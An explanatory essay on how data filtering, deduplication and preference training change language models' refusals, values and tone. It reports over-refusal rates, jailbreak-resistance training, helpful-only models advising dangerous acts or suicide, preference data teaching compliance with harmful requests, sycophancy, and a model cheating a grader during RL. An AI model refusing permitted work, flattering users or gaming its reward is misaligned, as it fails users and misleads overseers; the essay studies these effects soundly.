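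The result also depends on which text the developers embed. If they embed only the answers, short refusals will probably look like copies of one another. If they embed only the prompts, as in the financial recipe described earlier, refusals will be removed at an unusual rate only if the refused requests are alike. Embedding the whole conversation, as Llama 3's developers did, probably has an effect in between.

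A fall to 2.3% could matter. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on data with about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. But the 200 remaining refusals would be more varied than the original 1,000, so the model might learn more from each. If many of the deleted refusals were over-refusals, losing them could even help.

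No published study appears to measure how deduplication changes the share of refusals in fine-tuning data. The closest evidence concerns images. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) used SemDeDup, a standard semantic method, to remove half of a set of demographically labelled photographs of people. The share showing people outside the largest gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9%. The equivalent shares for skin tone and age also fell by about a percentage point.

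These shifts are much smaller than the one in the refusal example, perhaps because photographs of people vary more than refusals do. Slyman and colleagues also trained image-recognition models on a collection of about 375 million captioned images and on a version that SemDeDup had cut in half. Accuracy on a standard test hardly changed, at 89.9% and 89.7%, so developers who looked only at that test would have missed two other changes. The average gap between the sexes in how well the model recognised people's occupations and roles grew by 9%, while the gaps between age groups shrank slightly.

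The researchers reduced the loss of minority groups by changing which copy SemDeDup keeps. Their version keeps the image that most resembles the group least represented so far, rather than the one farthest from the centre of its cluster. Developers could use a similar rule for text, for example by keeping refusals to a wide range of requests.

### A content filter that changed who appeared

OpenAI also used classifiers to filter violent and sexual images out of DALL·E 2's training data, and measured the side effects. It set the classifiers to catch almost all such images, even if that meant removing many harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's policy.

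OpenAI then trained two copies of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data generated more images of men than of women. The model trained on filtered data generated images almost entirely of men, although the filters had nothing to do with jobs or gender.

OpenAI measured the change across the whole dataset by counting words in the image captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives similar explanations for the same kind of bias in that model.

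OpenAI corrected the shift by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It explains the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting each dog image twice in training restores the balance.

For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. An image's weight was the probability that it came from the unfiltered data divided by the probability that it came from the filtered data. If the classifier gave an 80% chance of "unfiltered", the weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would detect broad categories and not learn to reproduce the filter. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" differed from those in the unfiltered data by only about 1%.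 The retrained model's images were also much closer to the unfiltered model's on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

In the refusal example, giving each remaining refusal 4.7 times the weight of a non-refusal would return refusals to 10% of the training signal. But the training data would still contain only 200 different refusals, and the extra weight would bring back some of the repetition that deduplication was meant to remove. Reweighting also can't restore a category that a filter has removed completely.

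### Comparing the data before and after each filter

OpenAI's word counts took only a few minutes on a dataset of hundreds of millions of captions. Developers of language models could make similar counts of refusals, apologies, expressions of doubt, statements about the model itself, languages, lengths and subjects. Counting after each filter, not just at the end, would show which rule caused a change.

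How developers summarise these counts matters. In *STaD* (2026), researchers sorted test questions into 40 clusters by meaning and compared each cluster's share of the questions before and after filtering. The correlation between the two sets of shares was above 0.67 for all three tests, and the researchers concluded that the filter hadn't biased the mix of questions.

A high correlation can hide a large change in one category. Suppose the 10,000 examples in the refusal scenario fall into five categories with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and refusals are the smallest. If refusals fall to 2.3% and the other categories grow in proportion, the correlation between the old and new shares is 0.97, even though refusals have lost more than three-quarters of their share. Developers would see the drop immediately if they checked each category separately.

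STaD also compared a model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems before and after filtering. The filter cut the set from 1,324 questions to 773, and accuracy rose from 36.6% to 46.4%. The model had answered only 23% of the 551 removed questions correctly. STaD suggests that these questions were mostly ambiguous or faulty, but accuracy would also have risen if the filter had removed the hardest questions, as Llama 3's code filter did. Reading a sample of the removed questions could show which explanation is right.

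## Effects on refusals

Duplicate removal and other filters can change the share of refusals in a dataset. Several experiments vary this share directly and measure how much the trained model's behaviour changes.

### Measuring refusals

A good assistant declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a single refusal rate isn't enough to judge it. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) uses both H, the share of harmful prompts a model refuses, and B, the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything has a perfect H of 100%, but its B is also 100%.

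B depends heavily on which harmless prompts the test contains. Most chat models seldom refuse plain questions. Harder tests use harmless prompts that look dangerous, like the question about cleaning products. Declining such a prompt because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

Researchers also need a way to recognise refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) search the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes very little compute, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. Zbib and colleagues used a classifier and had two people label 300 of the same answers. The classifier matched the final human labels 88.7% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but it still made the models look better than they were. On a balanced part of the sample, its labels gave a B of 16.7% and an H of 82.0%,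 while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the classifier.

A model can fail to refuse a harmful prompt without giving a harmful answer. The human reviewers found 44 answers to harmful prompts that weren't effective refusals. Of these, 25 gave harmful help, nine refused only partly, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe. Many studies therefore report an attack success rate, which is meant to count only the harmful answers. Xue and colleagues, however, count every answer without a refusal phrase.

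### The share of refusals in the data

Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models that can handle Arabic and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts. They first trained the models on refusals alone. The table shows B, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, during training. Each step used 32 examples.

| Model | Before | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
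| ALLaM 7B | 19.3% | 30.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Fanar 9B | 29.2% | 46.3% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% | 26.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% | 9.5% | 15.7% | 37.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.4% |

Three of the models refused nearly everything after only 320 examples. Nothing in this data discourages refusals, so a model can fit it by refusing every prompt.

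The researchers then mixed refusals with helpful answers to ordinary harmless prompts. Each cell in the next table gives B, then H.

| Model | Before | 5% refusals | 20% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 17.7% / 92.4% | 25.8% / 94.7% |
| Fanar 9B | 28.8% / 74.7% | 8.6% / 79.0% | 13.3% / 86.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 26.1% / 93.5% | 34.9% / 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.0% | 32.4% / 95.8% |
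| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.8% / 92.0% | 27.8% / 95.8% |

With 5% refusals, four of the five models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. This roughly agrees with earlier research cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, in which about 5% was often enough. Fanar needed a larger share, and even its best setting, with 20% refusals, passed 90% in only two of three runs. On harmless prompts, the 5% share cut Fanar's refusals by more than two-thirds but more than doubled Llama's, so a ratio that works for one model may not suit another. However, the researchers didn't equalise the amount of training across ratios, so the ratio may not explain all of these differences.

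Among the settings tested, raising the target for H from at least 90% to at least 95% increased B by 8 to 23 points in four of the models. No setting brought Fanar's H to 95%.

For the larger Qwen model, the mixture with 5% refusals gave almost the same result as stopping refusal-only training after 10 steps, when B was 18.4% and H was 92.0%. Here, the ordinary harmless examples seem to have prevented the collapse without making the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

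The refusals in the training data were all in Modern Standard Arabic. When the researchers tested the best version of each model on Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters, all of them refused less than 90% of harmful prompts, and three refused less than 55%. The training data is a plausible cause, though the researchers didn't test this. If it is the cause, a language filter that deletes text in unusual scripts could create a similar gap in refusals.

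A model's political opinions also depend on the proportions of different views in its training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models on survey questions where the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. On questions that the training data covered, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the data did. A second round of SFT on balanced data removed an existing lean, but DPO on balanced data left most of it in place. If a filter skews the SFT data, later preference training may not correct the resulting lean.

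### Harmless prompts that look harmful

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used a form of rejection sampling to make two Llama chat models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and labeled each answer harmful or harmless by a vote of three classifiers. They kept a prompt only if it had produced both kinds of answer, and used one of the harmless answers as the training target. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2,388 prompts qualified, and nearly all the others had produced no harmful answers.

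They then trained on either the half of these prompts that most often produced harmful answers or a random half. In some runs they added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, paired with the model's own helpful answers. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Successful jailbreaks | Refusals of jailbreak-like harmless prompts | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
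|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse most prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whether or not they were harmful. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data undid much of this, but a few more attacks succeeded.

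When the training data included look-alikes, training on the hardest half of the jailbreaks led to fewer successful attacks than training on a random half, but over-refusal was 19 points higher. Developers who favour hard prompts may therefore make a model more cautious.

Gupta and colleagues' filtering results confirm that refusals cluster on certain prompts. To find helpful answers to harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, they sampled four answers to each and dropped the prompt if all four were refusals. The model refused 17.5% of the time. If every prompt had the same refusal rate, this rule would have dropped about 0.1% of the prompts, but it dropped about 9%. The model refused these prompts most consistently, so the filter removed the cases where helpful examples would have been most useful for training.

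Xue and colleagues explain why look-alikes help. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, which a model may learn to associate with refusal. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents mentions a filing cabinet, documents and an office. The researchers call such cues refusal triggers. To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. A Llama model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these rewrites before it was trained on refusals alone, and all of them afterward.

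They then fine-tuned this model on the refusals together with harmless examples, either about 22,000 from Alpaca, the general-purpose set, or 248 based on the rewrites.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of general questions | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refusals of prompts that look harmful | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
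| Harmful prompts without a refusal | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The 248 look-alikes worked much better than the far larger general set, though the model still refused more often than before. The look-alikes had to be close to the harmful originals. When GPT-4o rewrote them more loosely, dropping some of the original details, the refusal rate on general questions rose from 21% to 55–60%, about the same as with Alpaca.

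*Safety for Whom?* (2026) supports this finding with a different kind of refusal, in models trained to refuse certain political requests. Adding harmless prompts paired with the refused ones cut over-refusal near the boundary by 48 percentage points in one model and 53 in another. It also increased the share of requests that the models should have refused but failed to, by 3 and 4 points.

The wording of refusals also affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* compares training on full refusals with training on only the reasons for them, leaving out sentences such as "I can't help with that". Models trained on reasons alone refused fewer harmless prompts, with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples. A phrase filter that deletes the stock sentence but keeps the explanation could therefore reduce over-refusal. Deleting the whole example would remove the explanation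 too.

Filters that remove suspicious-looking prompts, as the RIP filter did, can make a model refuse more harmless requests, because they are likely to remove harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. This can happen when the dataset still contains refusals from another source, since the remaining harmless examples will be mostly generic, like those in Alpaca.

### How Olmo 3's values changed during training

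The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data and a copy of the model from every stage of training. In 2026, researchers used these copies of the 7-billion-parameter version to find out when its values changed. They gave each copy 43,960 queries, each of which set two values from a list of 265 against each other. A judge rated how strongly the answer favoured each value. The researchers then treated each query as a match between the two values and used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate a score for every value.

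The ranking of values changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO, less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during RL. The researchers suggest that RL had little effect because Olmo 3's RL used only tasks with checkable answers rather than preferences.

SFT, whose instruction data included explicit safety examples, caused a large rise in values that the researchers class as safe, a group that includes age appropriateness and responsiveness to trauma. DPO then caused a large change in the opposite direction, lowering the safe values and raising values from a group that includes goal orientation and luxury. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also found that training on Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data, made a model easier to jailbreak than it had been after SFT.

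Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training hardly changed a model's values, but they used different preference data and measured the model's stances on contested topics. A dataset could make a model more willing to help with harmful requests without changing its stance on immigration.

Preference training can also make a model less safe even when the labels favor safer answers. This happened when the Olmo researchers trained the SFT model on a dataset in which the chosen answers were less harmful than the rejected ones. They think the model became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than the ones Olmo would have written. The same could happen when developers apply best-of-k to answers from a less cautious teacher model, because even the safest candidate may be less safe than the student's own answer.

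In another test, the researchers ran DPO on a smaller set of Olmo's preference pairs, once as published and once with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. The swapped version changed the model's values more, mainly by raising values associated with refusal. It was easier to push the model further in the direction SFT had set than to reverse that direction.

### Why many measured values track refusal

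Many of the test's 265 values moved together, partly because of how the test defines them. The judge compares each answer with examples that range from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. For some values, the most strongly favourable examples are consistently refusals. For instance, a model can score highest on respect for intellectual property rights by declining to reproduce a protected text. A model that refuses more often will therefore score higher on all such values, even if it has no particular view on intellectual property.

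The researchers calculated the share of each value's strongest examples that were refusals, then compared these shares with the value scores of 12 leading models. Claude models tended to score higher on values with more refusals among their strongest examples, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 strongly tended to score lower on them. Much of the difference between these models' value rankings could therefore come from how readily they refuse.

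Refusal explains only part of why the values move together. A second test used queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't refuse, with no refusals among the examples. The values still moved together, though less closely, so the models also seem to have a more general tendency towards caution. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) offers some support for this. It sorts 266 values into four groups using the internal representations of a larger Olmo model, and one group consists of values related to harmlessness.

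The researchers also tested filters that remove the examples opposing a dataset's overall tendency. Training Olmo's SFT model on all of WildChat made it safer, and training it on only the safer half made it safer still, even though it saw fewer examples. Preference data intended to teach helpfulness made the model less safe, and the less safe half of that data reduced safety more than the full set did.

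This is direct evidence that a filter can change a model's values, but removing half of a dataset based on the trait being measured is a much stronger intervention than an ordinary quality filter. The result also may not extend to values other than refusal, since refusal was the only one of seven traits that changed with filtering in an experiment described in a later section.

### Preference data that taught a model to comply

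Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful change in Olmo 2 to particular training examples. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to "write a message spreading false information about a competitor", with or without "no more than 50 words" at the end of the request. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied with the one with the word limit 95% of the time. The model behaved similarly on other harmful requests with instructions about length or format.

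The preference data came from a process much like best-of-k. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from the rest. A refusal doesn't follow an instruction about length or format, so a rubric that rewards following instructions could favour compliance on prompts that include one. This may be why the extra instruction mattered, but Goodfire didn't test the rubric.

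Its researchers found the responsible examples with data attribution, which means scoring training examples by how much they contributed to a behaviour:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused after SFT but answered after DPO when the request included a format instruction.
2. For each request, they recorded the SFT model's internal activations on both answers and subtracted those for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. The average of these differences gave a direction that represents the change.
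3. They did the same subtraction for the chosen and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their differences pointed in the same direction as the change.

Most of the pairs at the top were answers to requests for explicit or demeaning content, where the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model.

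| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 models | 84% |

Removing 8% of the data prevented well over half of the harmful answers. This worked better than removing the same number of pairs using a judge's ranking, and cost about $30 in computing instead of $500. But the judge's ranking worked better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Removing or swapping pairs slightly increased over-refusal, and swapping also slightly lowered scores in school mathematics.

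Dropping whole models from the pool worked best, but the ranking methods disagreed about which four to drop. The 84% figure comes from the most effective set of four.

The pairs at the bottom of the ranking had the opposite pattern. In one, the prompt asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the chosen answer was a refusal. The model therefore learned from the data to refuse some fairly harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones.

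The same preference data can also affect two models differently. Zbib and colleagues applied DPO after SFT, using preference pairs that favored refusing harmful prompts and helpfully answering harmless ones. Three models refused fewer harmful prompts afterward. Llama refused more prompts of both kinds, and its B rose from 22.0% to 31.3%, even though the harmless pairs were meant to discourage refusals. With an earlier version of the data, two Llama runs that differed only in the intended order of the examples had B values of 29.5% and 74.8%, so results from a single DPO run should be interpreted with caution.

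### Spelling out when to refuse

Graders who are told only to prefer better answers must decide for themselves when a refusal is better. OpenAI had this problem with human graders. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that graders without precise instructions can make a model too cautious or judgmental. In one experiment, some graders preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped people elsewhere.

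The researchers replaced these judgements with simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate whether each was true of an answer. During RL, they added a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward model's score. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, this model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety feedback. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human feedback had lowered the combined score, probably because it made the model refuse too many safe prompts.

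### Training a model never to refuse

Some developers train models to comply with every request. They use these helpful-only models to test for dangerous capabilities, because an ordinary model might refuse to answer the test questions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests of several such models, including versions of Claude and a version of Alibaba's Qwen called Jinx.

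Removing refusals also changed other behavior. Jinx sometimes responded to harmless questions by advising users to do dangerous or criminal things. A helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of those expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Most of the models agreed with users who described delusions, and most still helped with harmful requests when instructed to refuse.

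The training was also sometimes incomplete. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests, and both this model and Jinx often expressed regret when the user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given.

The developers of these models haven't published their training methods, so the researchers trained three models of their own. They used SFT and RL on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The new models had many of the same problems. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, the resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. The compliance examples therefore seem to have caused the problems, rather than fine-tuning in general.

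Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a helpful-only model's behavior worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that an internal helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject, and that fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this more common.

The researchers avoided many of the problems by writing a constitution that describes a coherent helpful-only character, then adding questions about it to the training data. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests, but they gave fewer misaligned answers, expressed less regret and were more likely to refuse when instructed to. They still often agreed with delusions.

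Deleting refusals from a dataset, as Hartford did with WizardLM's data, is a milder step than adding compliance with harmful requests. The study's researchers came close to testing it when they fine-tuned several base models on mathematics transcripts alone, with no refusals and no harmful requests. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some still often refused harmful requests. Removing every refusal from the fine-tuning data therefore won't necessarily produce a model that never refuses.

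## Effects on tone

A change in tone rarely lowers test scores, so developers may notice it only when users complain. Such complaints led OpenAI to investigate why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### A reward that favoured goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI searched the model's answers for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a feature that lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT.

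By GPT-5.4, the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did. Training may not explain this gap. The personality's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, asked for playful language, and people who choose it may also ask about different things.

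OpenAI got more direct evidence by using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from RL to the same task with and without the two words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This figure doesn't measure how strong the preference was, but even a weak preference can add up. If a filter passed answers with goblins 10% more often than other answers, ten rounds of filtering and retraining would multiply their odds by about 2.6.

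OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they also rose without it by nearly the same proportion, starting from a much lower rate.

### From rollouts to training data

OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then reinforced the habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
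3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of these rollouts for SFT.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

OpenAI's measurements support the first three steps. For the fourth, OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't give the number or say how many began as Nerdy rollouts. The fifth step is an inference. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, which fits the loop. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the same reward may have affected it directly. Training a version of GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples could have distinguished between the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

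A controlled experiment shows when SFT could spread such a habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a small model answer 10,000 ordinary prompts under a system prompt that combined the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt with an instruction to mention goblins. They kept only the answers that mentioned goblins, fine-tuned models on them under various system prompts, and counted how often the fine-tuned models mentioned goblins.

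When the system prompt used in training described a particular character, the habit of mentioning goblins hardly spread to other prompts. On average, these models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. The Nerdy line also confined the habit, with a gap of about 62 points. But when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Training with no added system prompt also spread the habit widely.

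These results suggest that SFT on answers paired with the Nerdy prompt would have had little effect on ordinary answers. Training on the same answers without the prompt could have had a large effect, because the model would have learned the habit as part of its default style. OpenAI doesn't say whether its SFT data kept the prompts.

RL may spread a behavior to other prompts without any reuse of rollouts. Zhao and colleagues also used RL to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 42% to 55% under three other prompts, one of which forbade cheating. The goblins that OpenAI saw spread during RL could therefore have spread in the same way.

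OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins then became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. Choosing the words took some judgement because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction about goblins to the model's prompt in Codex. Llama 3's developers filtered apologies less aggressively, balancing them instead of deleting them all.

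Zhao and colleagues also contained the habit by mixing in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. When they did this for the model trained as "a helpful assistant", goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Developers can do this without knowing which words to look for, but they need a copy of the model from before the habit appeared.

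### Selecting answers for one attribute

OpenAI's case involved several rewards, datasets and models at once. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of selection more cleanly. They used best-of-k with one measurable attribute instead of a quality score, then fine-tuned a model on the winning answers. The candidates were either ten answers from Llama 2 7B or one answer from each of five models.

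Selection raised average length by up to 116% and lexical diversity by up to 43%. Lexical diversity is higher when a text repeats fewer words. Selection also reduced toxicity by up to 40%, measured on the most toxic of several continuations of prompts that often lead to toxic text.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on candidates chosen at random. This control matters because training on another model's answers can change a model's style even without selection. The table gives the results for the three largest changes.

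| Attribute and trained model | Before | Random choice | Selected for the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens, Mixtral | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity, Mixtral | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Toxicity, Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |

Selection contributed little to the increase in length, since choosing answers at random produced about 90% of it. For Llama 2 7B, selecting the longest of five models' answers gave shorter results than choosing at random (326 tokens against 344). Selection accounted for about half of the increase in diversity and nearly all of the fall in toxicity.

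When Shimabucoro and colleagues increased the number of candidate answers per prompt from 5 to 10 and then 25, the gain in diversity grew, but the gain in length did not.

Selecting for a milder tone can also affect refusals. In one of the paper's examples, the original model continued an angry political rant in the same style, while the model trained for low toxicity declined, saying it couldn't write profanity or insults. A toxicity score doesn't measure whether a polite response is an answer or a refusal, so a filter based on it may favour both.

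*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that reads text as individual bytes. The model was fine-tuned on short correct answers and then trained with DPO to discourage repetition. In the final test, only 0.2% of its answers were faulty by the paper's measure, but its written reasoning had shrunk to a median of 28 characters, from 136 and 210 in two earlier rounds. The preference for short answers may not be the whole cause, since DPO could also have contributed. After the fine-tuning step, the model still solved 92.7% of 300 school mathematics problems, so a developer checking only accuracy at that point would have had no reason to look at style.

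### What neutral prompts pass on

Developers can change a model's tone without selecting for any attribute. Shimabucoro and colleagues fine-tuned three models on a teacher model's answers to about 52,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca, using either Llama 2 7B or Mixtral as the teacher. None of the prompts targeted length, bias or toxicity, and general test results changed little.

The models' style changed much more. The average length of answers more than doubled when Llama 2 7B was trained on Mixtral's answers, and also when Mixtral was trained on Llama 2 7B's. Models trained on their own answers gave slightly shorter ones. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of the six combinations, and by 40% in the worst case, possibly because the new training had undone some of the models' safety training. One measure of social bias, concerning disability, rose from 7.7% to 13.9% when Llama 2 13B was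 trained on Llama 2 7B's answers.

In some cases, a student model's bias fell after it learned from a teacher with a higher bias score. Developers therefore can't predict a student's tone from its teacher's alone and have to test the student as well.

A student can also pick up its teacher's preferences as a judge. When asked to choose the better of two answers, models trained on another model's data agreed with that model more often, by up to 13.2%. The base model still influenced these choices more than the data did. But a developer who uses such a student to filter data may be applying some of the teacher's preferences without intending to.

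### A phrase that graders favour

Readers often complain that language models overuse the contrast "not X, but Y", especially when nobody has suggested X. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version. It appeared 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in the output of five commercial models as in a collection of human texts, although the people and the models were not answering the same prompts.

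The researchers then examined 307 uses in context. Only 1.3% were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary, usually because the context gave no reason to reject X or the answer had already rejected it. In the human texts, 33.3% were unnecessary, though that sample had only 33 uses.

To find out whether graders encourage the phrase "not X, but Y", researchers edited answers and compared the scores. Three of five reward models usually preferred it to the reordered "Y, not X", even when the contrast was unnecessary. They chose it in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Two language model judges compared the original with a version that kept only Y. When the contrast was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly favoured the original and GPT-6.1 Sol favoured it slightly. Neither judge's preference depended on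 whether the contrast was needed.

In one example, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title included a sentence denying that the title was merely about winning, which nobody had claimed. The judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. A filter using this judge would tend to keep such sentences for their rhetorical effect.

Peng and colleagues also found that the phrase became more common during post-training. Its frequency rose after SFT in all five open model families they checked, and again after DPO in the two families with a DPO version. In two public preference datasets, the chosen answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely than the rejected ones to contain it.

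This evidence is consistent with preference data spreading the phrase, but the researchers didn't retrain a model without those examples. Ten of the twelve open-model versions tested also used the phrase at about half the human rate or less, so the same stages don't necessarily lead to overuse. Something else in the commercial models' training may explain their much higher rates.

Overuse also depends on the kind of writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared three Claude models with human authors in English. The models used "not X, but Y" and similar contrasts about twice as often as people in speeches, but only about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Differences in the other five genres weren't statistically significant, and these two wouldn't have been either after a strict correction for testing seven genres. Boggia also trained a small add-on to a model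 that almost eliminated these contrasts in Italian, and could adjust its strength to match the human rate. Adjusting the rate suits the problem better than a phrase filter that deletes every example, because many contrasts are useful.

Developers may reduce one habit while others remain. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), research from the marketing firm Graphite, found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. It also used a set of well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers, but it described things by negation 12 times as often. Claude used comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as people, and Gemini used intensifiers 13 times as often. This may be because developers correct the habits readers complain about most, while less familiar ones pass their filters. These comparisons don't show which stage of training produced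 each habit.

### Praise and warmth

People often reward a flattering tone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 participants in which people gave higher ratings for quality and trust to assistants that validated them. Preference data from such ratings would tend to favour validation, and best-of-k sampling would then pass it on.

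Standard tests can miss changes in tone. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively validating, a problem its standard tests and preference signals had missed. Some developers now measure flattery directly. Anthropic reports average sycophancy scores of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, each from about 4,000 automated investigations, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The difference is small, and because the scores describe whole models, they can't show what any filter contributed. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of tone for the newest models.

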